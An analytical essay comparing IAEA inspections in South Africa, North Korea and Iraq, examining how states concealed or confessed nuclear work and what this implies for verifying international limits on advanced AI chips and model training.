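So the team also asked how much the plant could have produced. South Africa offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made its bomb-grade uranium, but the team replied that these were not enough. The team then got the accounts, information on imports, and figures for electricity consumption since 1980. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many happened to go back to the mid-1970s. A secret production run should have shown up in the registers of uranium fed in, the logs of which stages were running, and the electricity figures, so anyone hiding one would have had to alter all three consistently.

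By September 1993 the team had examined many thousands of records, and technical reports on details such as how much uranium the plant lost to chemical reactions. It concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. Any hidden stock from that plant would therefore have been small.

South Africa also let the inspectors visit every place they asked to see, but this revealed less than it might seem. In 1992 they went to Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp, were told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but it had dug two shafts for that purpose in the 1970s, and the report on the visit does not mention them.

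On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. Officials had finished destroying most of the programme's secret documents the day before. Enough records survived for inspectors to compare those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the uranium, with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. They concluded that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium it had received.

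Some doubts remained. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme used, or how technicians had taken apart the first device. The material accounts for a second enrichment plant still did not balance, though the IAEA gave this a lower priority because the plant was designed to produce uranium unsuitable for bombs. South Africa would not name the suppliers of some of its imported uranium. Accounting for the known plants could not rule out an unknown one, and the IAEA could say only that it had no information suggesting one existed.

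As far as anyone knows, the verdict was right. The IAEA had reached much of it before the confession, reporting in September 1992 that it had found no evidence of gaps in the declaration, so its judgement about the uranium did not depend on South Africa being candid about its past.

The best evidence was also dangerous to keep, so the inspectors advised South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings and components that revealed how the bombs worked. They advised keeping the archive for only three months, in case they had more questions.

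### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992. The following month it declared a small amount of plutonium, which *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) puts at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea told inspectors that it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990, at an unfinished plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

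Separating plutonium from spent fuel leaves liquid waste, and both the plutonium and the waste keep traces of how and when the separation was done. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. About 9% of the plutonium-241 decays within two years of separation, and about 14% within three.

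The samples contradicted North Korea's account. Briefing the Security Council, IAEA Director General Hans Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium implied waste that it had not shown. The analyses also suggested several operations instead of one. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel it supposedly came from.

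The mismatch showed that the declaration was wrong but not by how much, because a sample can show how plutonium was made but not how much there is. Blix could not say whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. The inspectors needed the rest of the waste to find out. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

The United States had given the IAEA satellite pictures of two likely waste stores, according to an account published by the United Nations. Two IAEA officials had visited one of the stores in September 1992 and seen a single storey containing military equipment. Pictures taken during construction showed another storey underneath, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

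Blix first asked for an informal visit. When that failed, the IAEA demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993, something it had never done at an undeclared site. North Korea answered that the sites were military and objected that the request relied on another country's intelligence. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

On 1 April the IAEA's Board found that North Korea was breaking its inspection agreement, and that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The Board did not find that North Korea had built a bomb or was building one.

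In a statement that the United Nations (1995) circulated at a conference on the treaty, North Korea attributed the mismatch to solution from a small earlier experiment that had gone into the waste tank. This might explain why the waste did not match the plutonium. It is harder to see how it could explain why the plutonium did not match the fuel, or why the lower storey of a building was buried.

The refusal on its own would have been weaker evidence. North Korea was secretive about most things, its enemies were holding a large military exercise in South Korea, and one of those enemies had pointed out the sites. Another place the officials visited that September had turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. But the IAEA mainly wanted to take samples, and it offered to discuss how to protect military secrets while doing so. A state worried only about those secrets should have found some version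 of this acceptable.

Nobody has established how much plutonium North Korea left out of its original declaration. *North Korean Plutonium Production* gave a possible range of 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* (2005) describes 8 to 9 kg from the main reactor as a worst case that experts still disputed. The Agreed Framework of 1994 postponed the question. In January 2002 the IAEA (2002) estimated that checking the declaration would take three or four years even with full cooperation, which it never received.

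North Korea's bomb test in 2006 confirmed the suspicions about its ambitions, but the plutonium it produced later made the old discrepancy almost impossible to resolve. In 38 North's *Estimating North Korea’s Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021), the American scientist Siegfried Hecker put the plutonium stock at 25 to 48 kg. The whole disputed amount from before 1992 could fit within the uncertainty of that estimate.

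### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

IAEA inspectors monitored Iraq's imported reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, throughout the 1980s. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, describes how Iraq developed a bomb programme during these inspections. After Israel bombed one of the reactors in June 1981, Saddam Hussein told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert spies. They tried several ways of enriching uranium and got one to work in January 1986. The following year they set up a group to build a bomb, at Tuwaitha itself.

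After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to finish a nuclear weapon within six months. The United States learned how far the programme had gone only after winning the war. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the IAEA, compared the agency in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Iraq had passed its inspections because the inspectors checked only what it had declared.

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. They also tied the lifting of sanctions to cooperation with inspectors from the IAEA and from UNSCOM, a new United Nations commission. Iraq then did most of what the Security Council wanted, but in secret. In 1991 it destroyed its stocks, along with many of the records that could have proved their destruction, and declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew.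 At one centrifuge laboratory, officials stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without any traces of enriched uranium.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons effort, defected to Jordan. Iraq rushed to admit everything he might reveal. Officials locked boxes of documents in a henhouse on a farm he owned and hinted that inspectors should look there, so that he would be blamed for hiding them. The CIA later concluded that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean, but at the time it looked like more proof that Iraq told the truth only when caught. UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden things, which meant asking to see military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, readmitted inspectors in 2002, and was invaded in March 2003.

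Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and eliminated its nuclear programme after the 1991 war (Kerr, 2004, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). But according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the opening part of Duelfer's report, Saddam wanted to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended, although he had no written plan. Iraq had also let its engineers design missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

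Duelfer's finding about the stocks is firmer than his finding about Saddam's intentions, which relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution. Still, Iraq in 2003 was probably a state with bad intentions and no forbidden stocks.

American intelligence had concluded the opposite a few months earlier. Coe and Vaynman observe that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, because analysts expected a state so good at hiding things to leave no direct evidence. On that view, an empty search is equally likely whether or not the weapons exist, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of empty searches should change anyone's mind.

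### Why obstruct inspectors with nothing to hide?

Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction to the transparency–security trade-off. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. To be certain that the programmes were over, inspectors would have had to learn a good deal that could help an assassin. Coe and Vaynman say that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these.

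According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Iraq had already lied, so each new admission made other governments less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam also had trouble getting his own state to cooperate, as junior officials feared that a disclosure would anger him even if he had authorised it. According to a Belfer Center notice for a seminar on this research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqi officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In an Oxford lecture, Braut-Hegghammer describes officials still arguing about what to disclose and what to deny in the last months before the invasion.

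The two accounts imply different remedies. If Saddam was afraid of what inspectors might pass on about his security, a neutral team that leaked nothing would have solved the problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off was Iraq's only reason to refuse inspections, however thorough. If Iraq was afraid of what inspectors would learn about its past, a leak-proof team would have been just as unwelcome, because it would still have had to report the old lies.

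The two accounts also predict trouble in different places. Coe and Vaynman's account predicts it at palaces and security offices, and Braut-Hegghammer's predicts it wherever an official had to produce a document or answer a question about the 1980s. Both kinds of trouble occurred. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with papers about the nuclear weapons effort, and those papers had little to do with Saddam's safety. The disputes over his palaces came mostly after 1995. So the cheater's dilemma seems to explain the early years better, and fear for the regime seems to explain the later ones better. Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq would have accepted everything if not for that fear looks too strong.

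*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts parts of both accounts but puts more of the blame on Washington. It argues that Iraq came to believe no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Iraq had good evidence for this. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

A simple condition shows how these pressures combine. A state with an old lie to confess gains by confessing only if

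gR > (1 − r)C

where

- R is what relief from sanctions is worth to it;
- g is how much confessing raises the chance of relief;
- C is the harm that the revelation would do;
- r is the chance that the secret will come out anyway.

Suppose R = 100 and C = 20. If the secret has a 10% chance of coming out, confession has to raise the chance of relief by more than 18 percentage points to be worthwhile. Once someone who knows the secret has defected, the chance of it coming out is about 95%, and confession has to raise the chance of relief by only a little more than one point. This fits Iraq's sudden honesty in August 1995. But if the other side has made clear that it will keep the sanctions even if the state confesses, g is zero and the state should keep quiet for as long as it can.

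### What separated the cheats

| | South Africa, 1991–93 | North Korea, 1992–93 | Iraq before 1991 | Iraq, 1991–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites | Raised no serious alarm | Samples contradicted the declaration | Raised no serious alarm | Turned up repeated omissions |
| Access to other sites | Granted on request | Refused at the two that mattered | Inspectors did not search for hidden work | Often granted, sometimes obstructed |
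| Records | Good for bomb-grade uranium, patchy for the rest | Did not resolve the mismatch | Hid the programme | Many destroyed |
| What was true | Complete declaration, as far as anyone knows | Undeclared plutonium, amount unknown | Secret bomb programme | No forbidden stocks after the early 1990s |

Several kinds of behaviour that governments treat as revealing did not distinguish states that were cheating from states that had disarmed. Iraq, which was cheating in the 1980s, and South Africa, which had disarmed by 1992, both appeared compliant at their declared sites. North Korea in 1993 and Iraq in the late 1990s both kept inspectors out of places the inspectors had good reason to visit, although Iraq no longer had the weapons. South Africa and Iraq both destroyed secret papers about their programmes. All three governments concealed some of their past nuclear work.

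The best evidence was physical and did not depend on the state's word. Inspectors could compare South Africa's uranium with the capacity of the plant that made it, and North Korea's plutonium with the waste from producing it. They had much less to compare in Iraq after 1991, because Iraq had destroyed its weapons without witnesses. South Africa had also dismantled its bombs in private, but the uranium still existed, and South Africa handed it over.

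South Africa's openness helped too, though by itself it would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Armscor had cleaned out its bomb factory before the inspection agreement came into force, so the government gave up fairly little by letting inspectors in. The records provided more useful evidence than the site tours did.

According to an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, these three cases led to the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The cases had shown that inspectors needed to check whether a state's declaration was complete, as well as whether it was correct.

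### What would carry over to chips?

Chips would be easier to count than uranium, but their past uses would be harder to investigate. Iraq enriched uranium while avoiding the foreign suppliers most likely to attract attention. A state could not acquire advanced AI chips this way, because they come from a handful of factories that keep sales records.

Coe and Vaynman similarly expect a ban on producing bomb material to need less intrusive checks than a ban on turning it into weapons. Plants that make the material are large, few and slow, whereas weapons work can be done quickly at many military bases and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Counting chips as they leave the factory resembles monitoring the plants, while finding out what the chips compute is more like searching the bases.

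Chips also wear out, so monitors would have less history to reconstruct. The team in South Africa had to reconstruct about fifteen years of production because old uranium is as usable as new uranium. If a fifth of working chips fail each year, only about 11% are left after ten years, so monitors could concentrate on recent sales.

Broken chips could be as hard to account for as South Africa's depleted uranium, because owners have little reason to keep careful records of things worth almost nothing. A state with ten million H100e that reported a 6% annual failure rate when the true rate was 5% could hide 100,000 working H100e. Inspectors would therefore need to see the broken chips or watch someone destroy them. Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses and then could not prove that it had told the truth. A state that scrapped its old chips without inspectors present could end up in the same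 position.

Sales records are also most useful when the inspected state does not control them. Nvidia's records could help monitors check a Chinese declaration, but chips made in China would come from factories under the Chinese government's authority. For those chips, monitors would need something like the South African method, comparing declared output with what the factories could have produced, given the memory and equipment they had bought and the hours they had run.

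Chips keep no physical record of their past use comparable to the isotopes in North Korea's plutonium. Once its memory is wiped, a chip that spent last month training a forbidden model looks like one that spent the month answering customers' questions. The main waste from computing is heat, which leaves no material that a state would have to bury. Electricity records would survive and show how heavily a data centre was used, but they wouldn't show what it was computing.

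Monitors would therefore have to collect evidence of how the hardware was used at the time, because they could not recover it from the hardware years later. They also could not rely on logs alone, because a government can falsify logs far more easily than it can change the isotopes in a waste tank. South Africa's records were convincing partly because staff had kept them for different purposes, including running the plant and auditing its finances. A compute regime could try something similar by comparing a company's job records with those of its power supplier, its customers and a monitoring device that the company did not control.

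Giving up a forbidden model would be harder to prove than giving up a bomb. A state could delete the model in front of inspectors, but they could not tell whether it had kept a copy. Destroying the chips as well would limit what the state could do with a copy but would not show that none existed.

A state could face the cheater's dilemma from its first declaration. If China declared its smuggled chips, for example, it would confirm the smuggling and might expose the suppliers. If it left them out, it would start its membership with a lie that would become more awkward to correct every year.

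A treaty could make correction easier by giving members a year or two to amend their declarations without penalty. South Africa revealed its bombs seventeen months after its first declaration, and the IAEA responded with more visits instead of accusations. A dishonest member could abuse such a period by declaring some of its hidden chips to appear candid while keeping the rest hidden. Monitors would have to check the amended total against factory sales, as they had checked the first one.
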